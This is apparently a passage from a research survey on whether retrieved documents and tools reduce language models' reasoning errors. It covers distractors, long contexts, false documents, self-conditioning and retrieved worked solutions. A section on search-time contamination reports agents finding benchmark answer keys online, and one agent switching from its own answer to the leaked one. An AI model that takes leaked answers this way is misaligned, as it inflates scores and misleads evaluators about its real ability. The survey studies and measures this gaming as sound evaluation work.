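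Most practical questions require much shorter chains of inference. In a large knowledge graph the researchers examined, a lookahead of 100 was longer than about 99% of the connections between points. Mathematical proofs come closer to the models' limits, since half of those in one collection had more than about 16 lines, though a line of a proof isn't the same as a step of lookahead. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones can probably handle longer chains.

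### The effect of training

If two models receive the same complete evidence, any difference in their accuracy comes from the models themselves. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 make a good comparison because DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. On an easier set of path problems, V3 solved 79% and R1 solved 96% with the same links in the prompt. Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 75%, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason, solved 99%.

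Training delayed the collapse on harder problems but did not prevent it. R1 and o3-mini could solve problems with larger lookaheads than V3 and GPT-4o could, but their accuracy also dropped to zero at still larger lookaheads. Reasoning models also write more intermediate steps before they answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of better weights from that of more computation per question.

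The gains between ordinary product versions were smaller. When the models in DeR² had the full list of concepts, GPT-5.2 made 13% fewer errors than GPT-5.1, Doubao 1.8 made 12% fewer than Doubao 1.6, and Gemini 3 Pro made 11% fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even these gains may not come entirely from better inference, since all three newer models also did better when given only the question and may have known more about the subject.

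Developers now train for this ability. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) names DeR² and another benchmark, CL-Bench, as tests of tasks that depend on structured reasoning rather than factual recall, and calls reliable performance on such tasks a basic requirement for its models. Scores on CL-Bench remain low. The company's *Seed2.0* page lists 20.8% for its largest model, 16.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 14.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. When the company upgraded the smaller Seed2.0 Lite in April 2026, the model's score on difficult competition mathematics rose from 76% to 79%, but its CL-Bench score moved only from 20.0% to 20.1%, so the gain in mathematical reasoning did not extend to reasoning from supplied material.

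Models also differ widely when they have to collect the evidence themselves. *VAKRA* (2026) requires chains of tool calls in which the model uses each result to choose the next tool and its inputs. As the chains grew longer, every model except GPT-5.5 lost over 50% in accuracy. An early inference error can prevent the model from obtaining a later fact, so the results don't measure inference alone. But the models worked on the same tasks, so GPT-5.5's lead must come mainly from how it used the tools.

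### How evidence can make inference easier

Training accounts for the clearest reductions in inference errors, but the form of the evidence also matters. A source may state a conclusion that the model would otherwise have to infer. For example, the sentence "Phobos is a kind of moon" replaces the three-sentence argument about Mars and planets. The model doesn't reason any better when given the conclusion, but it has fewer chances to make a mistake.

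Even the order of the facts can affect accuracy. Rameshkumar and colleagues included path problems without branches, in which the model only has to follow one link to the next. Accuracy still fell on very long chains when the links were in random order, but every model was almost perfect when the links followed the order of the path. The premises were identical in both cases, so the improvement can't have come from filling a gap in the model's knowledge.

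This result contradicts the strict claim that grounding can't reduce inference errors. A retrieval system that presents passages in the order the argument needs them might prevent some errors that a model would make with the same passages in a different order. A search agent that looks up each fact when it reaches the relevant step already works somewhat like this. Arranging the passages in advance is harder, because the system has to predict roughly how the argument will go before the model works it out.

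## Errors that retrieved text introduces

Grounding can fail to fix reasoning errors, and a document in the context can also cause an error that the model wouldn't have made without it. In DeR², for example, most models solved fewer problems with a full library than with no documents. The added text may distract the model, make its input too long, state something false, or preserve one of the model's own earlier mistakes.

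### Irrelevant sentences and distractors

Early evidence came from school mathematics. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) took 100 word problems that language models could solve and created many variations of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. One problem asks how much Maria will spend on soap in a year if a bar costs $8 and lasts two months. The answer is $48, but the added sentence says that Maria's neighbor buys new shampoo and moisturizer every ten months. One solution generated by a model began by stating that Maria buys a bar of soap every ten months and gave an answer of $960.

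OpenAI's Codex, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems but only 72% of those with an added sentence. It solved just 6% of the problems under every variation. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered accuracy more than unrelated ones. The prompt still contained all the premises, so the errors that the added sentences caused were inference errors.

Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy to 78%. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88%, but took about 20 times as much computation.

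Stronger models still lose accuracy on harder tasks. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) modified 11 existing tests by adding either a random document or a distractor written to resemble the question. The table gives two models' scores on three of these tests.

| Model | Test | Clean | Random document | Written distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
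| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Graduate-level science | 84.4 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multi-hop questions | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Competition mathematics | 93.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Graduate-level science | 78.2 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Multi-hop questions | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

The mathematics set has only 30 problems, so small differences there may be noise. Across all 11 tests, Gemini's harmonic mean score fell from 77.8 to 48.0 with written distractors. The harmonic mean gives the most weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary mean fell less, from 80.2 to 57.0.

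When Lee and colleagues gave the models a retriever and a calculator, scores rose on clean inputs, but with distractors present the models did worse with the tools than without them. The researchers think that an early wrong hypothesis carries over into later steps and prompts further searches, which add more irrelevant text. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that distractors made models' arithmetic less accurate, in addition to affecting their choice of approach.

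### Choosing passages that distract less

Search engines are prone to returning distractors, because they rank passages by similarity to the question. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) scores how strongly a passage misleads a model. The experimenter gives the model only the question and a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and tells it to decline if it lacks the information. The score is the probability that it answers anyway:

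distracting effect = 1 − p(model declines | question, passage)

*Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open models by giving them one passage with the answer and four distractors. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the distractors scored above 0.8 than when they scored below 0.2. The largest model, Llama 70B, dropped from 90.3% to 83.5%. Standard measures of search quality rate the two sets of passages equally because they treat all irrelevant passages alike.

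Trappolini and colleagues therefore propose a measure that subtracts for distraction. For k passages it is

UDCG = σ( (1/k) Σ u⁺ + (γ/k) Σ u⁻ )

For a passage that contains the answer, u⁺ is the probability that the model answers when given that passage alone. For any other passage, u⁻ is the negative of the distracting effect. The constant γ is 1/3, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Averaged over six models and five question sets, the measure's correlation with answer quality was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for nDCG, a standard measure.

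The same scores can guide reranking. From 25 retrieved passages per question, the researchers chose the best five, once by relevance alone and once by relevance and distraction together. Adding the distraction scores cut Llama 70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0% but raised its correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, because most of the avoided wrong answers became refusals. A working system would probably gain less, because the relevance labels came from a model that had seen the correct answers. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) shows that moving the good passages to the top can still fail if the distractors stay in the prompt.

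Another remedy is to train the model to ignore distractors. Lee and colleagues rewarded models for identifying the useful information in a noisy prompt as well as for answering correctly. With random documents, a small Llama model's harmonic mean across tests rose from 11.6 to 23.9, compared with 32.4 on clean inputs. The harmonic mean gives low scores extra weight, so it exaggerates the apparent recovery of more than half of the loss. Much of the gain comes from a single customer-service test, on which the score rose from 1.7 to 5.4. Prompting had helped Codex, but with written distractors it raised the average of another small model, Qwen3-4B, only from 24.6 to 25.0.

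Some newer models resist distractors well, as GPT-5.2 did in DeR², but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

### Length without distraction

Retrieved documents also lengthen the input, which can lower accuracy even if nothing in them is distracting. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the effect of length from that of distraction by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems.

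The researchers first checked that the models could still find the facts. When essays padded the input to about 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the facts and question word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on the exam still fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell by 48 points.

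In one example, given that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, a model correctly answered that x3 is 146. With 25,000 spaces before the question, it restated all the facts and worked out that x2 is 100, but then wrote that x2 was unknown and that the problem had no answer.

In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not use it. The model had the same usable words as in the short problem, but with 30,000 positions between the facts and the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

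| Task | Llama, short | Llama, with gap | Mistral, short | Mistral, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding listed numbers | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
| Exam questions | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| Coding | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Masking rules out distraction because the model has no access to the masked text. But the unusual gap it leaves probably accounts for part of the loss, since Llama lost 50 points on coding with the masked gap and only 19 with spaces. Accuracy also fell by up to 20 points when the spaces came first and the facts stood directly before the question, so distance between the facts and the question doesn't fully explain the loss. Du and colleagues suggest that training leaves models less able to handle positions far into a text.

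One remedy is to have the model recite the relevant facts, then answer from the recitation in a new, short prompt. On school mathematics problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it scored without the padding. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on a different test, where it had lost less accuracy to begin with. The method depends on accurate recitation, because the model answers without any fact it leaves out.

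Larger models lost less to begin with. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 on the exam questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 on the mathematics. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) likewise found that length did not generally limit performance, although the content of the padding affected some models. However, it tested prompts of only 2,000 to 5,000 tokens.

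Longer context can still lower accuracy on difficult problems. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) added extra material to the context of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 9–15% for four recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. The models also wrote much less reasoning for the same problems, in some cases 74% fewer tokens. The experiment doesn't establish whether the shorter reasoning caused the errors. If it did, a model might avoid some of them by reasoning for longer.

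*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) compares the effects of context length and the number of proof steps on accuracy. The two were almost perfectly correlated in the first dataset, so the researchers built a second one that asks for proofs of different depths from the same set of facts and rules. In the second dataset, longer contexts and deeper proofs each lowered accuracy by a comparable amount. Part of the length effect could be distraction, because a short proof leaves many of the supplied rules unused.

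### False documents against correct knowledge

A false document is worse than a distractor because it appears to answer the question. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) paired 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records and other facts with texts that contained the answers, then changed those answers by varying amounts. When GPT-4o could answer correctly without the text but the text gave a wrong answer, it adopted the wrong answer 61% of the time. Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Grounding caused these factual errors, so they count against the common view that grounding removes such errors.

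The models were more likely to accept a plausible falsehood than an absurd one. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory, but switched to 30 mg when given the reference text, which listed that dose. When the dose in the text was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when the dose was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Models also followed the text less often when they had assigned a high probability to the answer they gave from memory.

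The models followed the retrieved text partly because the standard prompt told them to use it. They followed it less often when the prompt invited them to use their own judgment than when it forbade them to. In a separate run, adding four more documents on the same topic also reduced how often GPT-4o adopted false answers, from 58% to 38%.

False documents matter more as models learn more. GPT-4o answered 47% of the questions correctly from memory and 94% with accurate texts. With false texts it would answer about 15% correctly, since it kept its own correct answer about a third of the time. Documents would help it on average unless more than about 60% of them were false. If a model already knew 90% of the answers, reached 97% with accurate texts, and was just as easily misled, documents would lower its accuracy once more than about 10% of them were false. This probably overstates the danger,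 because a model that knows more may also be more confident and harder to mislead.

Wu and colleagues' remedy compares the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers with and without the document, adjusts for their different scales, and keeps the answer that ranks higher. On questions where either the text or the model's own answer was right, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, removing just over a third of the errors. But the share of cases in which the model wrongly rejected a correct text also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

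Models can also make the opposite error and ignore a correct document, most likely on the questions for which people most need search. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which supplied text was least likely to change models' answers about facts that change over time or that people dispute. A fact's changeability predicted this resistance better than its popularity did. A system that simply relies more on the model's memory would therefore tend to preserve outdated answers.

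We can't assume that GPT-4o's 61% holds for current models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which models still relied heavily on retrieved text whether or not it was true. Later tests check more carefully what each model can answer without retrieved text. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) first asks every question without evidence, then adds a false document only if the model answered correctly. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) compares conflicting passages with the same number of passages that don't conflict, so that a longer prompt can't explain the difference. It also covers conflicts that arise while an agent is searching.

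### Mistakes that stay in the context

A model's own earlier mistakes can also mislead it if they stay in the context, as some invented references did in HALLUHARD. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires almost no planning or knowledge. The prompt lists common words, each with a number. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

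The researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves and included wrong totals at a chosen rate. They scored only the next addition, so an inherited mistake didn't count against the model. For example, if the history gives the total as 40 when it should be 45, and the next number is 7, the correct response is 47.

The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Length didn't cause this decline, because the largest models were nearly perfect at that turn when the history was correct. But even they got worse as the errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake.

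Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate when every earlier total was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the system removed old reasoning from the context between turns. Either could explain the improvement.

The running-total task is artificial, but similar failures occur in agents. Sinha and colleagues use descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks to estimate that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They caution that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

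Keeping only the most recent turns considerably helped models that don't reason before answering. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total, whereas an agent may need a fact it found fifty steps earlier. Asking models to recheck their work helped some of them at first, but the checks filled up the context and contained arithmetic mistakes.

Deleting a mistake can even make an agent more likely to repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models whose tool calls had failed. A record of the failure made every model more likely to write the same call again, and an instruction not to repeat it didn't help. But deleting the attempt and starting again was the worst option tested, because it restored the context that had led to the failed call. Training has worked better. *DeLoop* (2026), which turns an agent's own repeated actions into training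 examples, reduced loops from 57.3% to 6.1% for Qwen3-8B.

Clearing the context is even riskier when the agent has changed something outside the context, such as a database. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They edited the history, let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue, and measured how many of the next few entries were correct at the end.

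A note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, from 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%, possibly because the wrong value was still in the plan and the history no longer showed that anything needed fixing. The models may also respond more readily to a user's note than to their own past actions. The note's benefit is an upper estimate for practical use, because whoever writes the note has to know the correct value.

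In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether a database change had happened and whether the agent's history reported success or failure. When the change had not happened, agents completed 28% of tasks after a false report of success and 45% after an accurate report of failure. When the change had happened, they completed 49% after an accurate report of success and 38% after a false report of failure. Software that summarizes or repairs an agent's history therefore needs to check the database before it records a step as done.

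## Retrieving methods and worked solutions instead of facts

Retrieved documents can contain methods as well as facts. A textbook chapter of worked exercises shows how to solve a type of problem, and a system can search for that chapter just as it would search for a date. If such a document lets a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, grounding seems to have corrected its reasoning, contrary to the common view that grounding fixes only factual errors.

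### Solved problems as documents

In *When does Retrieval Work on Reasoning-Intense Tasks?*, Shi, Yen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 on three collections of programming problems and two of mathematics problems. For each problem, they looked for documents that use the same algorithm or theorem, mostly other problems with their solutions. They matched the documents by topic tags and checked the matches by hand, so a bad search couldn't explain a failure.

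Depending on the model and the task, the documents changed scores by −66% to +50% in relative terms. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), all four models did better with the matched documents than with random ones. Gains were small on two of the other collections, and scores often fell on the remaining two. Adding more documents rarely helped and made Llama 3.1 70B and a small DeepSeek coding model considerably worse.

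To explain the variation, the researchers examined solutions that had failed without documents. A model can misunderstand the problem, choose an unsuitable algorithm, or implement a suitable one incorrectly. The documents mostly helped models choose a better algorithm. In one USACO problem, a model had used linear search, which checks the possibilities one at a time. It switched to binary search, which halves the remaining range with each check, after receiving a document that suggested a faster method was necessary. With a million ordered possibilities, linear search can take a million checks, while binary search takes about 20. Many of the programs that the documents helped fix had originally exceeded the time limit.

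Implementation mistakes usually remained. In a problem about joining strings, a model's program failed to keep track of its previous state, and the model repeated the mistake even when the prompt contained a solution with a similar structure. Documents seldom corrected misunderstandings either, although one solved geometry problem showed a model how to label the edges of a trapezoid. The sample is small, and the paper gives its size as 75 problems in one place and 54 in another.

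Models of that generation could write a binary search on request, so the model probably had the method but failed to choose it. If choosing a method counts as inference, the document corrected an inference error. But the researchers had selected the document because it used the right algorithm, so they had largely made the choice for the model.

In a working system, the search has to make that choice. In *BRIGHT*, Su, Yen and colleagues (2024) found that even the best search systems of the time did poorly when the relevant document shared a principle with the question but not its wording. Reasoning explicitly about the question before searching improved the results by up to 12.2 points. A model may therefore need to reason fairly well about a problem to find the document that would help.

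### Rules paired with worked examples

A model that retrieves the right rule may still not know how to use it. In RAG+, Wang and colleagues address this by storing each piece of knowledge together with an example of its use. One entry is Euler's theorem on homogeneous polynomials, those in which every term has the same degree d. For two variables, it states that

x · ∂P/∂x + y · ∂P/∂y = d · P

The paired example applies the theorem to P = x³ + 3x²y + 3xy² + y³, works out both derivatives, and shows that the left side equals 3P. When a search returns the theorem, the system adds both to the prompt. The researchers mostly paired rules with existing problems for mathematics, but had a language model write the examples for law and medicine.

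The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each subject with the basic version of the system, averaged over seven models. In the legal test, models predict criminal sentences under Chinese law.

| Subject | No documents | Knowledge only | Knowledge and worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.2 | 62.0 | 64.1 |
| Criminal sentencing | 62.9 | 71.2 | 74.5 |
| Medicine | 63.5 | 67.3 | 68.5 |

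In every subject, the knowledge alone raised scores more than adding examples to it did. The examples helped more in some other configurations. For instance, when a model also reranked the retrieved passages, adding examples raised Qwen2.5-72B's score on sentencing from 77.5% to 87.5%. A few models did slightly worse with examples. An example may also contain facts that the rule leaves out, so the additional gain may not come from better use of the rule.

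### A broader collection

Earlier researchers often found that retrieval failed to raise scores on difficult exam questions, or even lowered them. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, attribute this to the collections those researchers searched, which were often limited to Wikipedia. They built a collection of 639 million documents that also includes textbooks, mathematics pages, scientific papers, computer code and discussion forums. Their system searches it once and pastes the best passages into the prompt.

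The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two sizes of Llama. MMLU Pro has ten-option questions from 14 subjects, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions that its writers designed to be hard to answer with a web search.

| Test | Llama 8B | With documents | Llama 70B | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
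| GPQA physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The smaller model's score on MATH rose to 52.7% when the system searched only the mathematics pages. When the system searched only an older copy of Wikipedia, the score was 46.1%, slightly below the model's score without documents. Competition problems require few encyclopedic facts, so the gain from mathematics pages probably came from theorems, methods and worked solutions.

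The larger model gained less on MMLU Pro and MATH, and its scores fell in all three parts of GPQA. This resembles the pattern for well-known facts, where retrieval adds little and can do harm. But retrieval helped QwQ-32B, a stronger model that its developer had trained to reason. Its score rose from 58.1% to 63.1% on the most reliable GPQA questions and from 91.0% to 93.2% on a sample of MATH.

### Stored reasoning traces

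Textbooks and web pages usually present finished solutions, without the false starts and checks that led to them. A reasoning model's trace, the text it writes before answering, also includes them. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a searchable collection from the traces an older Gemini model wrote for about 59,000 problems, roughly 90% of them in mathematics.

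Raw traces are repetitive and average more than 1,600 words, so a small, cheap model rewrote each one in three ways: as a short list of steps, as a summary of the key ideas, and as a list of likely mistakes and how to avoid them. The rewriting cost about $65 in total. For a new problem, the system retrieves the three closest entries and gives them to the model solving it as hints.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 60 problems of the 2025 and 2026 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition.

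| Retrieved text | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random passages | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics web pages | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Raw traces, in chunks | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| Lists of steps | 91.7 | 81.7 | 73.3 |
| Key ideas | 88.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| Likely mistakes | 93.3 | 81.7 | 76.7 |

All four kinds of trace helped all three models, while ordinary mathematics pages made them perform worse. Random passages didn't help, so extra text alone can't explain the gains. The models also weren't just borrowing from a stronger one, because the traces came from a model older than all three.

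GPT-5's best gain is only four problems out of 60. The paper describes the scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, but every score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems, which is very unlikely for such averages. The scores may therefore come from one attempt per problem and be noisier than they appear. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain of 20 to 30 points is too large for this noise to explain.

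In mathematics, retrieving the older model's traces, which record how it reached its answers, helped more than retrieving only its final solutions. With only the solutions, GPT-5's score fell to 81.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 68.3% instead of the 80.0% it had with traces. In coding, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with solutions (56.4%) than with traces (48.0%).

The source of the traces also mattered a lot. GPT-5's score on graduate-level science questions dropped from 83.8% to 52.0% with traces that gpt-oss-120b had written for the same problems. A bad method in the context can evidently reduce accuracy as much as a false fact.

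One AIME problem shows how the hints can work. Two sets of integers are cousins if they share no elements and their elements can be paired so that the two numbers in each pair differ by exactly 1. The task is to find the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. The set splits into separate blocks, and a block of k elements has k + 1 possible cousins. The total number of cousins is the product of these counts, so the task reduces to factoring 4,040 as 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101. The block sizes are then 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100, for a total of 107 elements.

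Without retrieval, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed this problem in all eight attempts. It began correctly each time but stopped mid-sentence, apparently because it reached the researchers' limit of about 16,000 tokens. With three lists of likely mistakes in its context, it solved the problem in seven of eight attempts. Wrong steps didn't cause the original failures, so a higher limit might have fixed them without any documents. Part of the model's large overall gain may likewise come from finishing sooner.

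### How a document can shorten a chain of reasoning

When a source states a conclusion, the model doesn't have to infer it, as with the sentence about Phobos. *How Much Can RAG Help the Reasoning of LLM?* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2024) makes the same argument about intermediate results. For example, a model that retrieves a lemma can skip proving it.

The model also has to separate the useful parts of the document from the rest. Suppose a passage says that Alice is exhausted and Bob is wide awake, and the question is how Bob feels. To disregard "exhausted", the model has to relate that word both to Alice and to the question. A language model has a fixed number of layers, and each can combine only so much information, so the layers it uses to filter the passage aren't available for solving the problem. Liu and colleagues conclude that retrieval can give only limited help with reasoning.

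The simple model of accuracy can express this trade-off. Suppose that the model has all the facts and needs m steps of inference, each correct with probability i. If a document replaces k of those steps but adds f steps of filtering, then

P(correct) = i^(m − k + f)

The document helps if the number of steps it replaces, k, is greater than the number it adds, f. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, its accuracy without the document is about 0.60. A clean passage that replaces four steps and adds one raises accuracy to 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. A cluttered passage that replaces one step and adds three lowers it to 0.95¹², or about 0.54. The accuracy per step, i, is 0.95 in both cases, so the model is no better or worse at inference.

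The limit on layers is less strict for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the network runs again for every token and can use what it has already written. Such a model can filter a passage first and then solve the problem, though this makes its chain of reasoning longer. Arabzadeh and colleagues report costs that are consistent with the idea that documents replace some of this writing. With the best form of rewritten traces, GPT-5's average cost per question fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents, even though its prompts were longer. But Gemini 2.5 Flash's cost rose, so hints don't always reduce the work.

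### When the search finds the answer

In the extreme case, the retrieved document states the answer, so the model can skip all the reasoning. Researchers publish many benchmarks online, so an agent that searches the web during a test can find the questions with their answer key and score higher without solving them.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, looked for such cases in three search agents from Perplexity. One of their tests was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields. On about 3% of HLE questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing datasets and models. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the answer in the copy, and switched to the copy's answer.

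When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions across the tests fell by about 15%. If this means 15 percentage points, leaks from that site added only about half a point to the overall HLE score. Search as a whole had a much larger effect, roughly tripling the score of Perplexity's deep research agent.

The researchers' check looked only for Hugging Face addresses, but other sites can contain the answers too. They therefore also restricted the search to pages from before each test's release. Scores on HLE fell somewhat but stayed well above those without search. If the search engine dated the pages correctly, pages that couldn't have copied the test were enough to produce much of the gain. An older page may still answer a question directly if the question's writer took the question from that page.

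Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, used a language model to check whether the pages an agent opened gave away the answer. They tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on 149 medical questions from HLE. It answered 23 correctly without search and 37 with it. They found explicit leaks on three questions, all of which the agent answered correctly. Even if it would have failed all three without the leaks, it would still have answered 11 more questions correctly with search than without.

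Leaks are far more common for older tests. On MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answer to about 24% of the questions, and its score rose from 72% to 87% with search. It answered about 95% of the leaked questions correctly. If those questions were otherwise of average difficulty, leaks account for roughly 5 of the 15 points. But leaks don't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing exam, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

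Leaks also affect systems that search only once. When Lyu and colleagues gave Google search results to Llama 8B, its score on MMLU Pro rose from 39.8% to 46.4%. When they then blocked Hugging Face and deleted every paragraph that shared a run of 13 words with the question, the score fell to 42.8%. This erased more than half of the gain, although such a strict filter may also delete some legitimate material.

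They filtered their own collection less strictly, removing a paragraph only if its overlap with a question exceeded 70%. Because the filter matches the question's wording, it also misses pages that give only the solution. Some of the gains on MMLU Pro and MATH may therefore come from answers that remained in the collection. This is less of a concern for the AIME results, because the competitions took place after other researchers had gathered the problems behind the traces.

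### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

HLE is a useful test of whether tools do more than find answers, because its makers tried to remove questions that a search could settle. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, they flagged questions that a model answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, then reviewed each one and deleted those whose answers were easy to find online. Search should therefore help much less on the remaining questions than on SimpleQA, although today's agents can find things that the models of early 2025 could not.

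The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report the 2025 scores for Grok 4. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* recorded the scores for DeepSeek's model in October 2026. The online summary *Humanity's Last Exam* gives the 2026 scores for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column shows how much of the original shortfall the tools removed.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Failures removed |
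|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 25.4 | 38.6 | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18% |

On SimpleQA, search eliminated about nine-tenths of GPT-5-thinking's failures. On HLE, tools eliminated less than a third of any of these models' failures. One would expect this difference if most HLE questions require more than finding a fact. The HLE gains are also hard to attribute to search alone, because Mythos Preview could run code as well, and DeepSeek doesn't specify which tools its model had.

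Tools narrowed the gap between DeepSeek's model and Mythos Preview from 14 points to less than 5. With tools, the DeepSeek model scored higher than Mythos Preview without them. Looking things up can therefore make up for some of what a weaker model lacks, whether knowledge or the ability to work out a result.

Leaked answers probably explain little of Mythos Preview's gain. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the test, had another model review every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if Mythos Preview had taken it from such a source. The review may have missed some cases, but the score still rose by almost 8 points.

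Comparisons on HLE will become less informative as scores approach the level where faulty questions and answers hide real differences between models. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes a corrected version called HLE-Rolling, which its makers updated in September 2026. They also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had kept private, which a search can't find unless someone posts them.

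### What the documents replaced

On the tests where researchers controlled for leaks, leaked answers explain only part of the gains. The documents also supplied methods and intermediate results, which the models applied to new problems. But none of these experiments shows that a model became better at drawing inferences from the same premises. In most cases, lookup replaced part of the reasoning, because someone else had already chosen the method or derived the result.

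This is still a problem for the claim that grounding does not fix reasoning errors. A model that knows binary search but fails to choose it has made a reasoning error, and a similar solved problem can correct it. The lists of likely mistakes may also correct such errors by prompting a model to check steps it could have checked anyway. The claim is more accurate for the steps after the model has chosen a method, since the programming models often repeated their implementation mistakes even when given a correct solution.

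How much a system gains also depends on whether its collection contains a similar problem. The stored traces came mostly from mathematics, and the best version raised AIME scores by 7 to 30 points, depending on the model, but raised scores on graduate-level science and programming by only 3 to 4 points. If no one has recorded a solution to a similar problem, the model would have to find the method itself.

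## Calculators, code execution and proof checkers

A program can compute an intermediate result that nobody has written down, which a search cannot return. When a model writes code and an interpreter runs it, the interpreter carries out steps that the model would otherwise write out itself, with a chance of error at each one. If grounding includes tool results, this is the most direct way for it to reduce inference errors.

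### Programs in place of written calculation

Two methods from 2023, PAL (program-aided language models) and Program of Thoughts, have the model write its whole solution as a program. *ToolLibGen* (2025) gives two reasons for leaving the computation to an interpreter. A model that generates digits as text can't guarantee a precise result, and describing a fixed procedure in words is inefficient. Given an object's mass and velocity, for example, a one-line function can return its momentum.

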